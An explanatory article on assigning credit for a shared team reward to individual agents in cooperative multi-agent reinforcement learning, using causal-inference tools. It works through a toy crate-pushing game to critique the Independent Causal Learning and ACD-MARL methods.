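# Using causal inference to attribute team results to individual agents in multi-agent learning

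## Shared rewards and what it means for an agent to cause one

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and learns to favour actions that tended to be followed by high numbers. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn side by side in one environment and all receive the same number, called the team reward. Examples include traffic signals in a road network, job dispatchers in a data centre and, more recently, teams of language models in which one model plans and others do the work.

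With a single team reward, the designer doesn't have to write a separate reward for each agent. Writing separate rewards is hard because, as Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) point out in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, only a small class of custom rewards is guaranteed to keep the best behaviour the same as under the original goal. But with a shared reward, each agent has to work out whether its own action helped from one number that depends on every agent. This is the credit assignment problem, where credit means the share of the team reward, or of the learning signal, that goes to one agent or one action. Causal inference, the study of when data and assumptions support claims about what an action changes, offers several methods for approaching this problem, which do not all answer the same question.

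### The team as a decision process

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is "partially observable" because each agent has only an observation, the part of the environment's state that it can see. It is "decentralised" because each agent chooses its action from what it has itself observed, with no controller choosing for everyone. At every step the agents act at the same time, the state changes, each agent gets a new observation, and the team gets one reward. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes the model as a tuple, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

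- I is the set of agents, and S the set of states, with a probability distribution over where a run starts.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes a joint action **a**.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** takes the environment from state s to state s′.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward, one number for the whole team.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action and the state it led to.
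- H is the number of steps in a run, and γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

An agent's policy, πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), gives the probability of each action after the agent's own history hᵢ of actions and observations. The aim is to find the set of policies with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of team rewards over a run. Local observation is enough to make this hard. Amato notes that the time needed for an exact solution grows doubly exponentially in the worst case, whereas the problem of a single agent that sees the full state can be solved in polynomial time. Most important here, the reward function R takes every agent's action as input and has no index i, because the reward is the same for every agent.

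In a small example game, three agents, A, B and C, stand at a heavy crate. They all choose at the same time whether to push or rest, without seeing what the others do. If at least two push, the crate moves and the team earns 10. Otherwise it earns 0. The game has one step and one starting state, and the agents observe nothing. Suppose for now that each agent pushes with probability 1/2.

### Why the learning signal is noisy

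Many learning algorithms are policy gradient methods, which adjust each agent's policy after a run to make the actions it just took more likely. The adjustment for agent i is proportional to R · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), where R is the return that followed and is the same for every agent. If A and B push in the crate game while C rests, the reward is 10, so the update makes C more likely to rest. Subtracting a baseline, a reference value for judging the reward, doesn't help if all three agents share the same baseline. With the team's average reward of 5 as the baseline, C still gets +5 for resting.

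*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives an example in which two agents collect resources on a grid for a shared reward of +1. One agent sees a resource and walks away from it just as the other picks one up elsewhere. Because the reward is positive, the learning rule may reinforce the first agent's walking away.

Such errors cancel over enough runs, provided the teammates' policies don't change. In the crate game, a pushing agent needs only one of its two teammates to push, which happens three times in four. A resting agent needs both to push, which happens one time in four. Pushing therefore makes the reward more likely, and C will eventually learn this, but slowly. If C compares one run in which it pushed with one in which it rested, the comparison favours pushing with probability 9/16, favours resting with probability 1/16, and is otherwise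 a tie.

Larger teams make this worse. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, analysed how much variance the other agents add to one agent's gradient estimate, and Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, condense the result into an approximate formula for N agents:

Var(ĝᵢ) ≈ σ²(self) + (N − 1) · σ²(others)

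The first term comes from the agent's own random choices and the second from the other agents' choices. Yang and Liu checked how the variance grows in a one-step game where each of N agents assigns a unit of demand to one of N resources and all share the penalty for congestion. The gradient in this game can be computed exactly, so they could measure the noise around it directly. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. That is a 640-fold rise for 300 times as many agents, somewhat faster than the linear growth in the formula. Keeping the error constant therefore takes more runs per update as the team grows.

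*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) considers N agents that each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and receive a reward of 1 only if they all agree. It states that the chance of a single run pointing the policies in the right direction shrinks in proportion to 0.5ᴺ. This holds if only unanimous 1s are rewarded. As printed, the game also rewards unanimous 0s, so by symmetry the true gradient is zero and there is no right direction. If only unanimous 1s are rewarded and there are ten agents, about one run in a thousand points the policies in the right direction, and the others produce no update.

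An agent's teammates also change their behavior as they learn. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) adds that agents struggle to distinguish their teammates' exploration (actions they try to see what happens) from randomness in the environment. The point goes back to a 1998 paper by Claus and Boutilier. According to Sunehag and colleagues, it showed independent learners failing on a seemingly trivial problem with two agents, three actions each and no state.

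### Lazy agents

A lazy agent is one that contributes little but still collects the reward for what its teammates do. The term's meaning has shifted somewhat since Sunehag and colleagues used it in 2017. They trained two agents as one combined learner and found policies in which one agent worked and the other did almost nothing. They argue that once one agent has learned something useful, the other's exploration interferes and lowers the team reward, so the second agent learns to hold back. In their example, a two-player soccer team is rewarded for the number of goals it scores. The weaker scorer's shots have worse results on average, so that player learns not to shoot.

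In that example the learning signal is accurate. The team scores fewer goals when the weaker player shoots at its present skill, and a perfect estimate of credit would give the same result. The player needs practice, which better attribution will not provide.

Later papers mostly mean something else by "laziness". *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses the word for agents that behave badly but earn positive rewards because others behave well. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, suggest that such agents may arise because they fail to understand whether they caused the reward. Causal attribution could help with this kind of laziness. It can occur in the crate game. If B and C always push, the team earns 10 whatever A does, so the reward never discourages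 A from resting.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models trained with ReMA, a framework that pairs a model for high-level thinking with a model that does the reasoning. After training, the reasoning model had much less influence on later steps than the high-level model did. Prompts that discouraged trivial responses helped only partly.

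### Credit across agents and credit across time

Credit assignment is older than team learning. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace it to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. They treat the single-agent problem as learning an action's influence over an outcome from finite experience. A common example is chess, where the reward arrives only at the end of the game but the final move can hardly deserve all the credit.

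That is credit across time, which teams also have to assign. With N agents and H steps, one return may have to be split among N × H actions. Splitting credit across agents adds another difficulty. A chess player has a record of every move it made, but an agent in a team often has no record of what its teammates did, and their policies keep changing. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, also separates the two problems, noting that a system with an orchestrator and specialist agents needs to split credit across agents as well as time. The crate game lasts a single step, so it only requires splitting credit across agents.

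### The crate game as a causal model

To ask whether A's push caused the reward, one needs a definition of "cause". Most of the work on this problem takes it from structural causal models. As Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it, such a model has four parts: background variables whose values come from outside the model, variables inside the model, a function for each inside variable that computes it from its direct causes and some of the background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the randomness sits in the background. For the crate game, with 1 for pushing and 0 for resting, the functions are:

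- A ← U₁
- B ← U₂
- C ← U₃
- R ← 10 if A + B + C ≥ 2, otherwise 0

Here U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent coin flips. Each line uses an arrow because it stands for a mechanism that one can replace without changing the others.

An intervention replaces the line that sets a variable. For example, do(A = 1) means replacing the line for A with A ← 1 and leaving the other lines unchanged. This differs from selecting runs in which A happens to equal 1. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with an espresso machine. The barometer reading predicts the boiler pressure well, but breaking the barometer and forcing it to zero doesn't change the pressure.

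For A there are four equally likely cases, depending on what B and C do:

| B and C | Reward under do(A = 1) | Reward under do(A = 0) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both push | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only B pushes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Only C pushes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither pushes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

So A's average effect is 5, although the difference is not 5 in any of the four cases, because A either decides the outcome or has no effect on it. This average also depends on the teammates' policies. If B and C each push with probability p, A's average effect is 20p(1 − p), which is 1.8 at p = 0.9 and zero once both always push. A therefore has less reason to learn to push as B and C get better at it.

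Observation alone would have given the same averages here, because A's coin is independent of the others. The averages could differ if there were a confounder, a common cause that influences both A and its teammates.

### What A contributed in one run

In the earlier run, A and B pushed, C rested, and the team earned 10. What A contributed to that result is a counterfactual question, meaning it asks what would have happened in a run that did occur if one thing in it had been different. The average effect of 5 does not answer this question.

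Kaddour and colleagues describe the standard calculation, which has three steps. Abduction infers the background variables from what happened, and here the coins must have been 1, 1 and 0. Action makes the replacement, A ← 0. Prediction recomputes the outcome with the same coins: B pushes alone and the reward is 0. A's push was therefore worth the full 10 in this run. Had C pushed as well, it would have been worth nothing. (Comparing the actual reward with the reward after a substitute action is also the idea behind difference rewards, an older technique.)

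To calculate a counterfactual, we keep the random noise from the run in question, whereas for an intervention we draw new noise, as if for a new run. Grimbly, Shock and Pretorius (2021), in *Causal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the ability to pose counterfactual queries the key feature that separates a structural causal model from a Markov decision process, the single-agent model that the Dec-POMDP extends to teams. A Markov decision process gives the probability of each next state but not the noise that determines which one occurs. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, linked Dec-POMDPs to structural causal models to study which actions were actual causes of a given outcome and how responsible each agent was for it.

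### Three questions, and what each one needs

Counterfactuals are easy to work out in the crate game because the recorded actions reveal how the coins landed. Usually, recorded actions don't reveal the randomness behind them, so we have to check whether a counterfactual is identifiable, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. If it isn't, collecting more data of the same kind will not help.

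This can go wrong in a variant of the game where B sees A's choice before acting. One version of B ignores A and pushes whenever its coin lands heads. Another copies A on heads and does the opposite on tails. Both push half the time whatever A does, so they produce identical statistics, even in experiments that fix any of the agents' actions.

In one run, A and C pushed, B rested, and the team earned 10. If A had rested instead, the B that ignores A would still have rested, leaving C alone at the crate, and the team would have earned 0. The other B must have had tails, so it would have pushed, and the team would still have earned 10. A's push therefore added 10 to the reward in the first case and nothing in the second, so we can't tell how much it contributed without knowing how B turns its coin into an action.

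Methods for attributing a team reward differ in which of three questions they answer:

1. Does an agent's data predict the reward? Recorded play can be enough for this. Tests of Granger causality, which check whether one series of measurements improves the forecast of another, go no further.
2. What does the agent's action change on average? This takes experiments that set the action, or else recorded play plus assumptions about what causes what. Kaddour and colleagues give a sufficient set: a known causal graph and no hidden confounders.
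3. What did the action change in this run? On top of a causal graph, this generally takes assumptions about the mechanisms themselves, including how the noise enters them.

Bareinboim and colleagues call the corresponding activities seeing, doing and imagining, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy. Each question needs stronger assumptions than the one before it. Kaddour and colleagues warn that many of these assumptions can't be tested with the data at hand, and that some may be untestable with any data.

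## Linking each agent's observations to the team reward

A run of a multi-agent task produces a record of each agent's observations at every step and the team's rewards. Independent Causal Learning (ICL), a method from Pina and colleagues, uses that record to determine which agents should learn from a reward. If an agent's observations seem to have caused the reward, the agent keeps it; otherwise, the agent learns as though the reward had been zero. *Deep cooperative strategies for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Pina, 2023) gives the intuition that an agent should take the team reward only if it had some impact on achieving it. But impact depends on what an agent's actions change, whereas the statistical ideas behind ICL concern prediction, and this mismatch causes several of the method's problems.

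### Granger causality and transfer entropy

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test for whether the history of one time series improves the forecast of another, beyond what the second series' own history can do. Later work extended the test to many series at once, as *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) recounts. For a team of N agents, one can write the reward at the next step as

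r(t+1) = g(o₁(≤t), …, o_N(≤t), r(≤t)) + ε(t+1)

Here oᵢ(≤t) is everything agent i has observed up to step t, g is a possibly non-linear function, and ε is noise. Agent i's observations "Granger-cause" the reward if g depends on them, meaning that at least two possible histories for agent i lead to different forecasts when everything else stays the same.

Transfer entropy measures how much the forecast improves. Thomas Schreiber introduced it in 2000, and his paper, *Measuring Information Transfer*, defines it through the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. An equivalent form uses entropy, H, the uncertainty about a variable in bits:

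T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ | past of Y, past of X)

If X's past adds nothing to the forecast, the two terms are equal and the transfer entropy is zero. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) notes that transfer entropy is equivalent to Granger causality for Gaussian variables.

The crate game lasts only one step, so to apply either idea, we have the agents play it repeatedly and record whether each one has its hands on the crate just before the reward arrives. If each agent independently pushes with probability 1/2, the reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and earlier rewards don't reduce it. Knowing that A pushed raises the chance of a reward to 3/4, and knowing that A rested lowers it to 1/4. Either way, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, so the transfer entropy from A to the reward is 0.19 bits. If we already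 know what B and C did, learning A's choice removes more uncertainty, 0.5 bits on average, because A decides the outcome in the half of all rounds where exactly one teammate pushes.

By symmetry, B and C get the same numbers. These numbers describe the whole series of rounds, so we can't use them to tell who earned the reward in a round where A and B pushed and C rested.

A second variant is worse for the idea. C always rests but can see whether A and B have their hands on the crate. The team now earns 10 in a quarter of the rounds, and C's observations predict every one of them. The transfer entropy from C's observations to the reward is 0.81 bits, which is all the uncertainty in the reward. A sees only its own hands and gets 0.31 bits. C therefore scores more than twice as high as A, which does half the pushing, even though blindfolding C would not change the reward.

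These uses of the measures are legitimate. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) distinguishes Granger causality, which rests on conditioning, from other theories of causation, which rest on intervention. In data from a sleeping patient, Schreiber found more information flowing from heart rate to breathing than the other way, but noted that both could be responding to a common external trigger, which would be a confounder.

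Granger causality recovers the true causal graph when the data include all relevant variables and no variable affects another within the same time step (Löwe, Madras and colleagues, 2020, *Amortized Causal Discovery*). Teams of agents tend to violate both conditions, because each agent sees only part of the state and the reward at a step depends on the actions taken at that step. The definition that Pina and colleagues use covers only observations and rewards, so it leaves out actions entirely.

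### The causality factor

ICL builds on independent Q-learning. Each agent keeps an estimate, Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), of the return it can expect if it takes action aᵢ after history hᵢ, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step it moves the estimate toward the reward it just received plus the discounted value of its best next action. ICL multiplies the reward in that update by a causality factor, cᵢ, which is either 1 or 0:

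Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α [cᵢ · r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the update, and the maximum runs over the agent's possible next actions a′. When cᵢ = 1, this is ordinary independent Q-learning. Setting cᵢ = 0 removes the reward but keeps the value of the next step, so an agent can still learn to head for places where it will later get credit.

The definition above applies Granger causality to a whole series, but ICL needs a value of cᵢ at every step. Pina and colleagues assume that cᵢ = 0 only when no change to agent i's past observations would alter the forecast of the reward. Under a strict reading, this condition would almost never hold. Even if an agent is far from any prey, a different history could have put it next to one and changed the forecast. Nearly every agent able to help would therefore get cᵢ = 1 all the time, and ICL would reduce to independent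 Q-learning.

In practice the authors don't test for Granger causality or compute a transfer entropy to get cᵢ. They write a rule for each task.

### The rules

Four of the tasks below come from the main ICL paper, counting the two sizes of StarCraft battle separately. The Warehouse task comes from a companion paper, *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023). In every task, the environment adds up the agents' individual rewards and gives each agent the total.

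| Task | What changes the reward | Agent i keeps a positive reward if |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey: 4 agents, 2 moving prey, 14 × 14 grid | +5 per agent when at least two agents catch a prey together; −0.01 per step | a prey was in its view one step earlier |
| Lumberjacks: 4 agents, 8 × 8 grid | +5 per agent when enough agents stand on a tree's cell to fell it; −0.1 per step | a tree was in its view one step earlier, and it saw at least as many agents, itself included, as one of the visible trees requires |
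| StarCraft: 3 against 3, or 5 against 5 | damage to enemies, plus a final reward for winning | an enemy was within its sight range just before the shot (all agents keep the final reward) |
| Warehouse: 4 agents, 10 × 15 grid, two agents to a box | +2 per agent for lifting a box, +5 for delivering it, −5 for dropping it at the wrong station | it was carrying a box at that step or the one before |

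These rules build in a lot of knowledge about the tasks. The Predator-Prey rule works only because its author knows that positive rewards come only from captures and that an agent has to be close to its prey to capture it. Writing the Lumberjacks rule also requires knowing that trees have levels and what the levels mean. The Warehouse rule uses a flag in each agent's observation that shows when the agent is carrying a box, which is nearly a record of who delivered it. This rule can still credit the wrong agents if one pair delivers a box while another pair is carrying a different one, since all four then keep the reward.

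Writing such rules brings back some of the work that a shared reward saves the designer. It's less work than writing a separate reward for each agent, since the rule determines only which agents keep the reward, not how much they get. But the designer, rather than the algorithm, has to work out who contributed.

As printed, the rules also discard penalties. Every rule in the table requires r > 0, so when the team reward is negative, cᵢ is 0 for every agent and the penalty never reaches the learning update. This removes the step penalties in Predator-Prey and Lumberjacks on every step without a capture or a felled tree. The loss may do little harm, because discounting already favors earlier rewards.

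This matters more in Warehouse. Lifting a box and then dropping it at the wrong station earns each agent +2 − 5 = −3 under the real reward, but +2 under the rule, so the agents are rewarded for a mistake. They may still learn to deliver boxes correctly, because correct deliveries earn more. A rule that tested whether the reward was non-zero would keep the penalty for the agents that carried the box.

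### Results with the hand-written rules

Pina and colleagues gave every ICL agent its own neural network and trained each method six times per task. They compared ICL with independent deep Q-learning, which is the same algorithm without the causality factor, and with QMIX, which trains the agents centrally. QMIX combines the agents' Q-values into a single value for the team during training, and its agents share one policy network.

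In Predator-Prey and the smaller StarCraft battle, all three methods learned to solve the task. ICL did so sooner than QMIX, and independent learning ended with slightly lower performance. In the larger battle, ICL again improved fastest at the start, while the results of independent learning fluctuated heavily. The methods differed most in Lumberjacks. QMIX solved the task easily, ICL took longer but reached the same level, and independent learning never achieved a good reward.

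In Warehouse, Pina and colleagues compared ICL only with independent learning, and they report a much higher team reward for ICL. They also counted the boxes that each agent delivered. The four agents delivered roughly equal numbers with ICL, but with independent learning some delivered very few and agent 4 delivered almost none. Agent 4 is a clear example of a lazy agent, but the counts come from one successful episode per method, so we can't tell from them how often independent learning produces such an agent.

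The behaviour counts for Predator-Prey and StarCraft come from somewhat more data. Over 50 episodes of Predator-Prey, the ICL teams caught more prey and spread the captures more evenly. Over 20 episodes of each StarCraft battle, they spread their shots more evenly, although some independent learners fired more often than the ICL agents did. In Lumberjacks, the ICL agents stayed much closer together, which helps when a tree needs several of them, but that measurement again covers a single episode.

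The factor seems to help independent learners, at least on small grids and in small battles, but it's less clear that causality is the reason. The rules give ICL information about the task that independent Q-learning doesn't have, and they reward agents for being near the target when something good happens. An ordinary bonus for approaching prey or picking up boxes might have worked as well. Neither paper compares ICL with such a bonus, so the experiments don't show whether the improvement comes from causal attribution or from the extra information about the task.

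### Where the rules give the wrong credit

An agent can have a prey in view without helping to catch it. In the crate game, the corresponding rule would be "agent i keeps the reward if the crate was in its view". All three agents stand at the crate, so they always keep the reward, just as they would without the rule. When A and B push and C rests, C still receives the full 10 and becomes more likely to rest.

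In Predator-Prey, an agent that stands near the prey while two teammates catch it gets credit in the same way. The rule can still reduce one kind of laziness, because an agent that stays in a far corner now earns nothing and has a reason to come closer. But once the agent is close, it gets the same credit whether it helps or only watches.

The opposite error is to deny credit to agents that help from a distance. For example, an agent that drives a prey toward two teammates but has lost sight of it by the step before the capture gets no credit, even if the capture would have failed without that agent's help. Q-learning can pass value from a reward back to the earlier actions that led to it, but only if the agent is eligible for the reward when it arrives. Pina and colleagues exempted the final reward from the rule in StarCraft because dead agents can't see any enemies but may have helped to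 win.

A more precise rule, like the carrying flag in Warehouse, would fix the bystander problem. In the crate game, agent i would keep the reward only if it pushed. If everyone pushes half the time, an ICL agent then receives an average of 7.5 for pushing and 0 for resting, while an ordinary independent learner receives 7.5 and 2.5. The rule widens the gap between the two actions from 5 to 7.5, which should speed up learning.

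The rule can also credit an agent for an action that has no effect. If B and C always push, A's push changes nothing, yet the rule gives A 10 for pushing and 0 for resting. If each push also takes 1 from the team reward, the team gets 8 when B and C push and A rests, and 7 when all three push. An independent learner compares 8 with 7 and rests, which is best for the team, but an ICL agent compares 0 with 7 and pushes, so the team gets 1 less each round than it could.

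That example is relevant to the only theorem in the main ICL paper, which states that multiplying the reward by cᵢ preserves the convergence of Q-learning. The proof treats updates with and without the reward as separate cases, then concludes that the modified values settle at a local optimum, just as the unmodified ones would. Even if this is correct, the optimum is for a different reward, and the best policy for that reward may be worse for the team. The proof's starting point is also doubtful, because the usual guarantee for Q-learning assumes that the environment's rules are fixed, which isn't true for an agent whose teammates are also learning.

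### Learning the factor from data

Pina and colleagues also tried to eliminate the hand-written rules. Their second multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) method, ACD-MARL, learns the causality factor with Löwe and colleagues' Amortized Causal Discovery (ACD).

ACD addresses a practical nuisance. Most methods for finding causes in time series fit a new model to every new system. Löwe and colleagues noticed that different systems often share their dynamics and differ only in what connects to what. Two groups of neurons may have different wiring, for example, though a connected pair behaves in the same way in both. ACD therefore trains one network, the encoder, to read a set of time series and output a probability for each possible arrow between them. A second network, the decoder, predicts the next step of every series from the current values and the arrows. If the encoder puts no arrow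 from X to Y, the decoder can't use X to predict Y. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL[q(z | x) ‖ p(z)]

where x is the data and z is the set of arrows, drawn from the encoder's output q. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second is a penalty for arrow probabilities that stray far from a prior guess, p(z).

On a benchmark of five coupled oscillators, ACD scored 0.952, against 0.647 for linear Granger causality and 0.560 for transfer entropy. The score is the chance that a method ranks a real arrow above an absent one, so guessing gives 0.5. On simulated brain scans, ACD scored 0.688 and mutual information scored 0.728. All of these samples shared one graph, which removed ACD's main advantage. Löwe and colleagues write that their assumptions about shared dynamics can't be verified in practice, and they leave open when ACD is guaranteed to find the right graph.

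To apply ACD to a team, Pina and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They collect successful episodes, in which the team solved the task. An episode with N agents gives N series of observations and one series of rewards.
2. They smooth the series with a filter that fits a polynomial to a moving window, and normalise the rewards.
3. The encoder outputs one graph per episode, as a table with N + 1 rows and columns. The last column contains the arrows into the reward, and those entries are the factors cᵢ.
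4. The decoder, a recurrent network, predicts the next observations and reward. The authors train the whole model separately for each task.
5. The trained encoder then supplies cᵢ while a new team learns with the ICL update.

Pina and colleagues found that predictions from one agent's observations alone were inaccurate, so ACD-MARL needs the observations of every agent collected together during training. The agents can still act on their own afterward, but the method loses some of the independence that was one of ICL's advantages.

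Some of the other choices fit the goal poorly. Because each episode has only one graph, an agent that helped with the first capture but did nothing during the second gets the same factor for both. The smoothing window covers 49 steps of a 100-step episode. This kind of filter is normally centred, so each smoothed value draws on up to 24 later steps, which undermines a test of whether the past predicts the future.

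Keeping only successes can also create patterns that don't exist in the full data. In the crate game, the agents' coin flips are independent, but among winning rounds, B always pushed when A rested and only two-thirds of the time when A pushed.

### How well the learned factor matches the rules

Pina and colleagues scored ACD-MARL against the ICL rules, which they call the ground truth. A false positive is an arrow from an agent's observations to the reward where the rule gives none, and a false negative is a missing arrow.

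| Task | Agreement with the rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| Lumberjacks | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| StarCraft, 5 agents | 87% | 12% | 1% |

The paper presents this as evidence that causal relations exist in these tasks and that ACD can infer them. But the ground truth consists of the paper's own rules, with all the faults described above. If the rule for Predator-Prey credits a bystander and ACD-MARL does too, the match appears in the table as a success. Nobody removed an agent or changed its action to see what happened to the reward. Doing so would have been easy in a simulator and would have given a standard that didn't depend on intuition.

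Even as a measure of agreement, the percentages are hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how often the rules withhold credit. A trivial model that credits every agent every time would have no false negatives, and in Predator-Prey it could agree with the rule up to 71% of the time. It would beat ACD-MARL if ACD-MARL correctly withheld credit in fewer than 3% of cases. The published figures don't rule this out, though it may well be false. The trivial model could also beat ACD-MARL on the other three tasks, including the one with 95% agreement, where it could reach 96%.

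*Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023), a shorter version of the work, reports that most of the errors are false positives. They account for 29 of the 32 percentage points of error in Predator-Prey and 28 of the 33 in Lumberjacks. The paper argues that these false positives "boil down to simple independent learning". This is right about the update, because with cᵢ = 1 the agent learns exactly as it would have without ICL. A false negative is worse, because it takes a reward away from an agent that may have earned it.

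Still, a false positive is an agent that got the reward even though it did nothing by the rule's standard, which is the case the method was meant to correct. The prior may be one reason for the many false positives. It treats "arrow" and "no arrow" as equally likely, so nothing in the training objective favours graphs with few arrows.

The better evidence for ACD-MARL comes from how its agents behave. These experiments used easier versions of the tasks that don't need the whole team, with one prey for five agents, one tree, or one enemy. Over 300 episodes of the five-agent StarCraft version, only two of the independent learners fired any shots, while the other three roamed around. With ACD-MARL, all five took part. The learned factor evidently carries some useful information, since no hand-written rule assigned credit in these runs. A control that withheld rewards equally often but at random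 would have shown how much.

If two agents can beat an enemy, having all five shoot at it may not be an improvement. Pina and colleagues argue that idle agents would be useless on a new team or a harder task, which is plausible, though they didn't test it by moving agents between teams. In this version, QMIX won only erratically over three runs, while ACD-MARL reached the optimal win rate, so taking part and winning went together at least in this case.

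### Later work

*A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Causal Discovery and Inference* (Briglia, Mariani and Zambonelli, 2025) cites ICL but differs from it by including actions in the causal model. Each agent first acts at random, and a standard causal discovery algorithm builds a graph from its observations, actions and rewards. During learning, the agent uses the graph to estimate the distribution of rewards under do(a) for each action a, given its current observation. It then rules out the actions with the lowest scores. This restricts each agent's choices without dividing the team reward, so the method is related to ICL but does not replicate it.

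The results were mixed across three tasks that needed increasing amounts of cooperation, with 10 runs per setting. Adding the causal model to independent Q-learning helped in the least cooperative task, where agents steer to their own goals, but hurt performance in the other two, flocking and giving way in a narrow corridor. In those two tasks, the causal model improved QMIX and value decomposition, which train agents together. Briglia and colleagues suspect that most of the failures arose because each agent learned its causal model alone while its teammates were changing.

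They also explain that a learned causal model is hard to check in this field because the obvious check requires the true model of how the agents and the environment interact, and anyone who had that model wouldn't need reinforcement learning. Briglia's 2026 doctoral abstract, *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, still lists determining when and why causal learning is needed at all as a research aim.

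Other researchers have replaced the hand-written rules with a language model's judgement. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) trains a separate reward for each agent on rankings from GPT-4o. In an example episode from a rescue game, one agent's learned reward rises when it saves a victim and when it makes a crucial turn toward the right target, which a "target in view" rule could miss. The reward falls when a teammate makes progress while the agent does nothing special. This discourages standing by, but in the crate game it would also punish C for resting when A and B already had the crate moving.

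## When recorded play misleads about an agent's effect

ICL and ACD-MARL estimate an agent's importance from recorded play in which nobody set the agents' actions from outside. In such play, the team can earn far more when an agent acts than when it rests, even though its action has no effect. The usual reason is a confounder, and teams have many of them because agents that cooperate well tend to react to the same events.

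### A signal that two agents follow

A new game has two agents, A and C, and a signal that is on in half of all rounds. Each agent acts with probability 0.9 when the signal is on and 0.1 when it is off, and neither sees what the other does. The team earns 10 if A acts and 0 if A doesn't. C's action has no effect.

Suppose the log contains the actions and rewards but not the signal. To find the average reward when C acted, we first need to know how often the signal was on in those rounds:

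P(on | C acts) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

In those rounds A acted with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the average reward is 8.2. When C rested, the signal was on with probability only 0.1, so A acted with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the average reward is 1.8. Comparing these averages gives C credit for 6.4 out of a possible 10. This estimate is wrong, and a longer log would make it more precise without correcting it.

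The error arises because C's action carries information about the signal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this as the general reason logged actions have different outcomes from imposed actions. Whether we forced C to act or to rest, the signal would still be on half the time and the team would earn 5 on average.

If the log includes the signal, S, we can get this answer without forcing anything, by using the back-door adjustment formula:

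E[R | do(C = c)] = Σₛ E[R | C = c, S = s] · P(S = s)

The formula weights each signal value by how often it occurs overall, while the naive comparison weights it by how often it occurs in the rounds where C took action c.

| Rounds | Reward when C acts | Reward when C rests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal on | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Signal off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All, as recorded | 8.2 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
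| All, adjusted | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Inverse propensity weighting gives the same result by dividing each reward by the probability of C's action given the signal. In 1,000 rounds, C acts about 450 times with the signal on and 50 times with it off. The team earns a total of 4,050 in the first group of rounds and 50 in the second. Dividing these totals by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 4,500 and 500, which add up to 5,000, or 5 per round.

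The "back door" is the path C ← signal → A → reward, which starts with an arrow pointing into C. According to Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a set of variables is enough to adjust for if it blocks every such path and contains nothing that the action itself affects. A's action also lies on the path, so adjusting for it would work as well as adjusting for the signal, and a log is more likely to contain it. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, use this idea to predict the next state s′ from agent i's action:

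P(s′ | do(aᵢ), h) = Σ P(s′ | aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, h) · P(a₋ᵢ | h)

Here h is the recorded history, and the sum runs over the teammates' possible actions, a₋ᵢ. For the reward in the signal game, the formula gives 5 for both of C's actions, because A acts in half of all rounds and the reward is then 10 whatever C does.

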